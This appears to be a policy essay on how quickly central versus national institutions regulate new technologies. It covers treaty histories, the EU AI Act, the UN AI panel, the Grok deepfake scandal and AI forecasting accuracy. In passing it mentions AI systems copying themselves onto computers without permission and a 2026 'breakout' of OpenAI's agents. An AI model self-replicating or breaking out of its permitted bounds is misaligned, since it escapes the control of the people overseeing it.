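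Canfil tested the idea on 450 national security lawyers. Each wrote an advisory brief on whether a treaty applied to a hypothetical new technology. Canfil randomly varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. General wording led the lawyers to agree more often that the treaty applied, even when the technology was unprecedented and the client would have preferred otherwise.

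The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has about 350 words, and states applied it to new weapons for five decades without amending it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, is over 200 pages long, and states had to amend its lists of chemicals to add the novichok nerve agents that Russia had developed. They did so in November 2019, about 20 months after attackers used novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the amendment affected which chemicals countries had to declare and open to inspection.

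An AI treaty could similarly forbid any system that copies itself onto computers without permission, instead of listing today's kinds of model. That would cut operating time whether one body or many governed AI. Somebody would still have to check compliance, and inspectors usually need detailed lists.

### The dates side by side

Operating times in this table start from the event that gave the body its task. For the first safeguards and the seabed rules, that event was the body's founding. For the later nuclear measures, it was an accident or discovery, and for the rest, it was the formal start of talks or a request.

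| Body or agreement | Proposal or start of talks | Text agreed | In force | Founding time | Operating time for later measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 3.6 years | First general safeguards: 3.5 years. Accident reporting treaty: 5 months. Additional Protocol: 6 years |
| International Trade Organization | Late 1945 | Mar 1948 | Never | Abandoned after 5 years | None |
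| GATT | Apr 1947 | Oct 1947 | Jan 1948 | 9 months | Uruguay Round: 7.6 years |
| WTO | Apr 1990 | Apr 1994 | Jan 1995 | 4.7 years | Fishing subsidies: 20.6 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | Apr 1995 | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 9.9 years | Not applicable |
| Paris Agreement | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 4.9 years | Not applicable |
| International Seabed Authority | Nov 1967 | 1982 | Nov 1994 | 27 years | Exploration rules: 5.7 years. Mining code: unfinished after 32 years |
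| IMO | By Mar 1948 | Mar 1948 | Mar 1958 | At least 10 years | Voluntary ship code: 9.2 years. Binding code: 14.8 years if on time |

Among the seven that took effect, the median founding time is 4.9 years, close to the four years assumed in the illustrative model. Operating times look much longer than the 2 years assumed for an existing central body. Their median is about 7 years, counting the ship code once, in its voluntary form.

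If an existing central body took 7 years to act instead of 2, it would still act before the last of ten separate regimes, at 8.8 years, but after the last of three, at 5.5. A body that states had to found first would take about 12 years, later than both. These comparisons are rough because the separate regimes' three-year average is invented, and real regimes may also be slower.

### Picker's conditions for delay

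Colin Picker's *A View from 40,000 Feet* (2001) looks at how technology has shaped international law over a long period. Picker argues that some treaties came too late to be relevant and others too early to manage the technology accurately. The seabed treaty's original mining terms are a good example of the latter. Negotiators may also misunderstand a complex technology or depend on the industry for their technical data.

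Cihon and colleagues report that Picker found international law had responded quickly to some technologies and slowly to others. They also take from Picker two conditions that slow down central regimes for new technologies: clearly unequal stakes among states, and a large gap in expertise among states or between states and industry.

Space law was one of the quicker cases. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the Outer Space Treaty came into force ten years later, before anyone had landed on the Moon. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but created no central body. The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly all the rockets and far more at stake than other states, but their interests were similar and each feared what the other might put in orbit.

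The IAEA fits less well. In 1953 a handful of countries knew far more about nuclear technology than everyone else, which should have slowed progress, yet the agency was among the faster in the table to be founded. This is probably because the United States wanted the agency and could offer reactors and fuel to countries that joined. The United States disliked the seabed treaty, and in that case its lead in technology slowed progress. Unequal stakes seem to give the leading state a large say over the timetable, which it can use to speed up or delay an agreement.

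Rabitz points to another obstacle to using foresight to make rules sooner. When a technology is new, nobody knows much about it, and the few countries that have it want different rules from the others. Both problems ease as the technology spreads, but by then companies, infrastructure and habits have grown up around it, and new rules tend to copy existing practice. If a warning brings negotiations forward, they take place when states disagree most. The Chernobyl treaty suggests that writing the text early and seeking binding agreement when governments are ready could partly solve this problem.

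### How far to trust these cases

These cases are not a random sample, because Kyoto, the Uruguay Round and the mining code are famous partly for how long they took. Few people write about the International Telegraph Union, which twenty European states founded at a conference in Paris from March to May 1865. Before then, clerks on some borders had to copy out each telegram and hand it to the neighbouring country's office, so every government gained from common rules. Including more technical unions like this one would probably make central bodies look faster, but they would be weak evidence about problems that require states to give something up.

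Leaving out failures, by contrast, makes founding an institution look quicker and surer than it is. A table of existing institutions would omit the International Trade Organization and the nuclear authority proposed in 1946, neither of which was established. Similarly, an average of completed rules would omit the mining code, which is the slowest and is still unfinished.

Central bodies may also get the hardest problems. Suppose easy problems take 2 years and hard ones 10, whoever handles them. If eight out of ten problems given to central bodies are hard, compared with two out of ten for separate regimes, central bodies will average 8.4 years and separate regimes 3.6. Central bodies would look more than twice as slow, even though their structure had no effect on speed.

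Few cases allow a comparison of central and separate arrangements on the same problem, but nuclear safeguards do to some extent. The United States signed its first agreement to share civilian nuclear technology, with Turkey, in June 1955, and kept the right to inspect what it supplied. It had dozens of such agreements by the time the IAEA approved its first general rules in 1961. From the 1960s it handed many of these inspections over to the agency, which had been slower to start but eventually covered far more countries than the United States could have covered alone.

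The American seabed law of 1980 let the government license American companies, and several other industrialised countries passed similar laws. The United States issued exploration licences in 1984 and rules for commercial mining in 1989, five years before the Authority existed. But these rules mainly served companies that wanted to mine, and no government could use them to stop another country's ships. Norway was able to open a fjord to tests of autonomous ships in 2016, before the IMO had been asked to consider them, because the fjord was in its own waters.

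Delay has different effects in AI than in these cases because the legal default differs. Members of the seabed treaty may not mine the international seabed without a contract from the Authority, and many shipping rules assume a crew on board, so delay mostly held the new industries back. In most countries, a developer may train a more capable AI model unless a rule forbids it. A central body that took 32 years to write its mining code would have protected the seabed for most of that time, but if an AI body took even three, several generations of models might have had no binding limits.

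## How quickly central and separate AI institutions have moved

The UN's scientific panel on AI held its first meeting in March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. By then, China and the European Union had binding rules in effect for systems like ChatGPT, and Britain had founded an AI safety institute.

No central body has power over AI worldwide, so nobody can directly measure how quickly one would act. The closest examples are a UN panel and forum that can only advise, a new organisation led by China, weapons talks that any state can block, and the EU, which has real power but only over its own region.

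### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report proposed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and in September 2024 UN member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy. They then spent eleven months negotiating the terms, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, and the panel met the next month.

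About 17 months passed between the commitment and that meeting, although the plan was modest. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, writes that in 2024 states had "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious.

A smaller group of governments had already produced a similar report faster. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on AI safety, with advisers from thirty countries. The interim version appeared six and a half months later, in May 2024. The UN panel released its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). That was 21 months after the Compact, more than three times as long as the Bletchley group took. Most of the extra time went on agreeing the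 panel's terms and choosing its members. The summit's British hosts could settle these matters for their own report without a vote of the whole UN. The UN process did, however, create a permanent panel, and all UN members had a say in it.

The panel has worked quickly since it was founded, publishing its brief on the July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's agents that September. So most of the UN's slowness in recognising problems came from the time it took to set up the panel. The panel has no power to decide what to do about those problems.

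That job falls to governments, which met for the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, and the second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next co-chairs are likely to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Even if the New York meeting succeeds, governments will have reached only some common understandings three and a half years after the advisory body started work, and they will still have to negotiate any rules. They would have to move much faster to produce a framework within a year, as Guterres requested.

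Lack of attention no longer explains the delay. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced it would join before 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, but not the United States.

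The organisation went from proposal to signature in less than a year, which is fast for a formal organisation. Governments took almost three years to agree the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In both cases, a leading power backed the organisation. However, signing an agreement does not give an organisation staff or a work programme, so its founding is not yet complete.

The World AI Cooperation Organization seems to have little power. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no authority to inspect developers, write binding rules or penalise anyone. China presumably got 29 signatures in a year partly because signing required so little of the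 other governments. The organisation is therefore better evidence that a willing major power can quickly found an international body than that it could quickly found a regulator.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments were warned very early about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Chesterman traces efforts to regulate them to around 2009, when specialists formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013, and the first UN talks followed in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Few such weapons were in use at the time. Besides the warning, governments had an existing forum and years to prepare, which is about as much as an advocate of foresight could want.

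Twelve and a half years later, on 21 November 2026, a review conference of the convention ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties instead asked a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed.

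*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened in the last days of the conference. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. During Friday night, the supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, all that remained was a promise to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and all three were gone by half past three.

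A better forecast would not have changed this, because everyone at the conference had already heard plenty of warnings. The case is weaker evidence about what a central body with real power would do, since the convention has no authority over a state that objects. But the governments that refused to negotiate a protocol would hardly have agreed to create such a body. Meanwhile, armies have started to use the weapons. Chesterman notes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them against Russia, and a ban may be harder to agree once more armies depend on them.

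### The European Union's AI Act

The EU is the closest thing to a central AI regulator with real power. Its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries, including any whose government voted against it.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their purpose and put the heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT arrived nineteen months later and had no single purpose, since the same model could write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful, and reached a deal in December 2023. They adopted the Act in 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. The duties for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025.

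The Commission began early but did not anticipate ChatGPT, the product that mattered most. The early start still helped, because lawmakers could add the new rules to a bill already before them. The Act took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a bill proposed on the day ChatGPT came out would have come into force in early 2026.

The high-risk duties have been much slower. Most were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm CMS. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to delay them, which was adopted on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new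 start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. These dates are between six and a half and seven and a half years after the Commission first proposed the AI Act.

Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. These are all problems of implementation. In the illustrative model, members took at most a year on average to carry out a central decision. The Act's high-risk duties will first apply more than three years after it entered into force, which is about as long as it took to pass the Act.

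The amendment itself took only seven months, which is some evidence that a central body like the EU can adapt, although it is probably easier to agree to relieve companies of a duty than to impose one. The approaching deadline also helped, because without an agreement the duties would have started in August with the standards unfinished.

### Safety institutes and summits

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, and the United States announced its own the same week. Neither government needed a new law or anyone else's consent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Further summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

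The governments changed direction just as quickly. Chesterman points out that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes within two years. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Paris summit replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its title, and many who attended thought it was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

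A government that can found an institute in months, without passing a law, can also redirect it easily. An international body founded by treaty would be harder to redirect, which is a drawback when the body is out of date but an advantage when its members lose interest. Neither institute can forbid a developer to release a model, so they are comparable to the UN's scientific panel rather than the EU.

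### California, New York and Congress

California's legislature took up its first frontier AI bill in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A lighter law, enacted a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after the legislature took up the first bill.

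New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Copying like this can shorten the wait for later regimes, although New York had already started on its own bill.

Congress has been slower than either state. In early December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which goes much further than the state laws. Most of one proposal's measures would not apply until 18 months after it passed.

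California matters far more to governing the most powerful models than its size suggests, because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. The state can regulate them without a treaty or an act of Congress, but it cannot regulate developers in Beijing, and Congress could still override its law.

### Measured from the release of ChatGPT

Measuring every institution from the same event makes these efforts easier to compare. The starting point is rough, because the EU had been working on its Act for nineteen months by then and most of the other efforts began later.

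| Measure | Governments covered | Binding? | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority temporarily stops ChatGPT | 1 | Yes | 4 months |
| China's rules on generative AI services take effect | 1 | Yes | 8½ months |
| Bletchley Declaration; Britain's institute launched | 28 and the EU; 1 | No | 11 months |
| Interim scientific report from the summit group | 30 | No | 17½ months |
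| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 27 | Yes | 2 years 8 months |
| California's frontier law takes effect | 1 state | Yes | 3 years 1 month |
| UN scientific panel first meets | All UN members | No | 3 years 3 months |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement signed | 29 | No rules yet | 3 years 7½ months |
| New York's frontier law takes effect | 1 state | Yes | 4 years 1 month |

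Separate governments acted first, as supporters of separate regulation would expect. But the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied five months before California's law and covered 27 countries. A regional central body therefore applied binding rules to the most powerful models before Congress or any American state did, even though it had to satisfy far more governments.

Voluntary measures tend to be quicker than binding ones, whether the effort is central or separate. The Bletchley Declaration came almost two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied, mostly because the declaration required less.

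Italy and China are exceptions, since their binding measures came before the declaration. Italy's regulator applied an existing data protection law, and Chinese government agencies wrote the rules without waiting for a new law. Binding measures can be quick when a regulator or agency already has the authority to impose them.

### Fake nude images

A fairer test would compare how central and separate institutions handle the same problem at the same time. AI tools that create fake nude images of real people allow this comparison, because dozens of governments faced the same scandal in the same week.

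Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. The first cases of users asking it to undress women in photographs appeared in May 2025, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*, and by late December such requests had become a trend. On 3 January 2026 Reuters and others reported that users were making sexualised images of women and children on a large scale. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 such images of children.

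#### The first month

Some governments acted before those reports. After complaints from French lawmakers, Paris prosecutors said on 2 January that they would investigate. The same day, India ordered X to take the images down and report back within 72 hours. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January.

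That day xAI announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would refuse to generate such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", though the company did not name them, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia restored access before the end of the month.

A few governments had thus persuaded a company to change its product in many other countries as well as their own. But part of the change applied only in countries with a relevant law, so people elsewhere got less protection. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

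#### Investigations under existing law

The EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to look for risks in their services and reduce them before harm occurs, which is a kind of foresight. The Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents on Grok, and on 26 January it opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks.

Vergnolle's study of X's risk reports suggests why the Commission got no early warning about Grok and learned of the problem at about the same time as everyone else. None of the three reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X wrote the forecasts itself and had an interest in making them reassuring, which is a weakness of any arrangement that relies on developers to report their own dangers.

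The Commission's investigation and Ofcom's are the closest match between a central body and a separate one, because both regulators were applying existing online safety laws to the same company, X. Ofcom opened its case two weeks earlier, but by mid-October it had only reached the phase in which it would decide whether X had broken the law. The Commission had no result by 3 December, more than ten months after it started. Ofcom's two-week lead is small compared with those ten months, and the Commission's eventual decision would cover 27 countries rather than one.

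Central authority may have slowed the first action in one respect. X has its European headquarters in Ireland, but when people called on the Irish media regulator to act, it replied that it was working through the European Commission. France could move sooner because its own prosecutors still enforced criminal law.

#### The EU ban

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also came to include a ban. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025, several weeks before the scandal, for unrelated reasons. Digital Policy Alert's timeline for the ban begins with the position that member governments adopted on 13 March 2026. Negotiators agreed on the whole package on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

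The EU ban covers any AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers also need adequate safeguards against such uses before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still in draft on the day it took effect, with a consultation open until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

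The timing was lucky for the EU. If the scandal had broken a year earlier, the EU would have had no bill to amend, and the Commission would have had to draft one.

#### Scoring the responses

Days in the table run from the reports of 3 January 2026. A response counts as recognised when officials first commented or acted in public, and as decided when they adopted a measure instructing somebody to stop. The binding score is 0 for a voluntary measure, 1 for an investigation that could end in a penalty, 2 for an order against one company, and 3 for a law that applies to every provider.

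| Response | Recognised | Decided | In effect | Binding score | Countries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's order to X | Day −1 | Day −1 | Day 2 (deadline) | 2 | 1 |
| Indonesia's block | By day 7 | Day 7 | Day 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Malaysia's block | By day 8 | Day 8 | Day 8, lifted in January | 2 | 1 |
| xAI's own restrictions | By day 11 | Day 11 | From day 11 | 0 | Partly worldwide |
| Ofcom's investigation | Day 2 | Undecided on day 284 | – | 1 | 1 |
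| European Commission's investigation | Day 2 | Undecided on day 334 | – | 1 | 27 |
| EU ban | Day 2 | Day 177 | Day 333 | 3 | 27 |
| UN child safety pledge | By day 184 | Day 184 | – | 0 | Global forum |

The last row is the closest thing to a UN response. Guterres announced the pledge at the Geneva dialogue along with several other initiatives, so the scandal may not have prompted it. The timing still gives a sense of the UN's pace, since its voluntary pledge on children's safety came a week after the EU had adopted a binding law that also protected adults.

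Separate governments were much faster to take a first action. Indonesia's block came 326 days before the EU's ban took effect. The ban, which started in December, came far too late for a woman whose photograph was circulating in January.

The EU did much better on coverage. If its 27 members had each passed their own ban, with random delays like those in the illustrative model, the average delay would have had to be as short as three months to give an even chance that all of them finished within 333 days. Few parliaments pass laws that fast, and some would probably have waited to see what their neighbours did. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia also stopped only one product for a short time, and users there could have switched to another app.

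The comparison depends heavily on the starting date. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first apps of this kind to around 2019, and California and Virginia banned some sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020. The first separate regimes therefore acted within about a year of the apps appearing, while the EU took seven years. But the early American laws mostly targeted people who made or shared the pictures, and did not stop a large company from offering the tool to millions of users six years later.

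#### How far the comparison goes

The blocks were executive orders under existing laws, whereas the ban was new legislation, which would have been slower in Indonesia too. Ofcom and the Commission used similar powers and moved at nearly the same speed. The Italian and Chinese responses to ChatGPT fit this pattern. Existing authority seems to explain the quickest responses better than whether that authority is national or central.

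Vergnolle asks whether the EU should have enforced its existing rules vigorously instead of adding new ones. On speed alone, the question is fair, because the ban passed and took effect in less time than the Commission has spent on its unfinished investigation. She also notes that the US administration was pressing European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less. If that pressure slowed the investigation, a different institutional structure might not have helped much.

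Fake nude images are also an unusually easy problem for separate governments. Officials could see the harm to their own citizens, they all agreed that at least the images of children were unacceptable, and each could cut off access within its own borders. They would have none of these advantages with a dangerous model still inside a foreign laboratory, and might not even know it existed.

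## Whether AI development can be forecast well enough to act early

A government that cannot see what a foreign laboratory has built must rely on forecasts of what the laboratory is likely to build. The case for a central body with foresight depends on such forecasts being good enough to justify a rule before the harm occurs.

Many forecasts are too vague for a regulator to act on. A regulator told that AI will transform society by 2040 still doesn't know what to forbid. To write a rule, it needs to know which capability is coming, roughly when, what harm could follow, and how confident the forecasters are. Suppose they gave a 40% chance that, within two years, a public model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The regulator could then decide which models to test, what to test for, and when the tests had to be ready.

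Forecasts also have to reach far enough ahead. In the illustrative model, an existing central body needed two years' warning to act on time, and ten separate regimes needed about eight years' warning for an even chance that all ten would do so. If forecasts are reliable only one year ahead, both will usually be late.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. In early 2004, when Facebook was a website for Harvard students, it could easily have followed almost any rule, but nobody had a reason to write one about foreign interference in elections. By the time governments wanted such rules, Facebook had about two billion users.

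The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may get stuck with weak or badly aimed rules, and those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed.

One response is anticipatory governance, which the political scientist David Guston helped develop. It means building the capacity to manage a new technology while intervention can still work. Officials look for early signs of change, consult widely, and adjust their policies as they learn. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, stress that the aim is not to predict the future with certainty. This approach eases the dilemma because a government can take several small steps instead of choosing one moment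 to act. But it only works if the institution can revise its rules quickly, and most older international bodies took years to do so.

### The record of AI forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions about world events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

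| Result that AI achieved by 2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general records, did worse. But technology does not always arrive sooner than forecasters expect, and both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

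Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

Forecasts for a single year have gone better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research and fairly close on two other tests. Their forecast for a set of professional cybersecurity tasks was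 far too low, at 62%, when the best model scored 82%. These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those with longer timelines did about as well on the questions for 2025.

The institute now runs a continuing survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies. The experts' views differ widely. On average, about half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

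#### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems, of which people had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Within about a year, AI had therefore done what the median expert gave it a 10% chance of doing by 2027.

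The panel's forecast may still be scored as correct, because LEAP's question depends on when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, treats a problem as solved. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 2% will probably score well, but a regulator who read it as the chance that AI could do the mathematics by 2027 would have been badly misled.

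Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more accurate forecast than the panel. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need another year or year and a half. A competitor solved it first, about 20 months later. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited his statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Developers know things that outside experts don't, but they also benefit from making their products sound powerful, so a regulator cannot simply believe their forecasts.

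#### Forecasts overtaken during the survey

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when LEAP asked its panel to forecast it for the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

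Forecasts for the more distant future are too broad for a regulator to use in deciding when to have a rule ready. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that does nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals at a comparable cost. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, a range of 26 years.

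Forecasts one year ahead have been useful on many benchmarks, but those three or more years ahead have mostly been too low. This weakens the foresight argument, because even the existing central body in the illustrative model needed two years to act.

### What forecasters expected of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains its 43 hardest problems. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best models solved about 5 or 6% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

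Few people expected this. In 2025, traders on the play-money betting site Manifold thought the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of the year would most likely be 10–20% (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). That was reasonable, since GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A second Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, covered the end of 2026.

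| Best Tier 4 score by the end of 2026 | Traders' probability, February 2026 | Traders' probability, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

Traders did expect rapid progress, since a score of 65% would have been five times GPT-5 Pro's. But four months before GPT-6 Astra's result, they saw a 1-in-25 chance of that result or anything close to it. The market was small, with 24 traders in February and 33 in May, so a few well-informed people could have moved it.

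On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but part of the jump may have come from the corrections. Within days of the release, traders in a different market (Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*) put the chance of a score of at least 80% that year at 98.9%.

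OpenAI's access to problems cannot explain much of the latest FrontierMath Tier 4 result, GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the first 48 private Tier 4 problems, which might have inflated its models' scores. But GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems now kept private, so it missed at most one of those OpenAI had not seen.

Experts on the LEAP panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath's easier tiers. In mid-2025 the best score was 19%, and the median expert expected it to reach 75% by the end of 2030. By June 2026, traders on Manifold saw a 99% chance that the best score would reach 80% that year, about four years ahead of the experts' forecast.

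A regulator could also have misread low scores on Tier 4 as a sign that rapid progress was unlikely. LEAP's more sceptical forecasters cited those scores as a reason to doubt that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026, AI beat Tier 4 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem. A low score on a hard test shows what today's models cannot do, but it is weak evidence of how long that will last.

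### From capabilities to harm

To write a rule, a regulator has to predict what people will do with a capability as well as when it will arrive, because some capabilities, such as solving research mathematics, may endanger nobody. Forecasters have found it much harder to predict how people will use a capability than when it will arrive.

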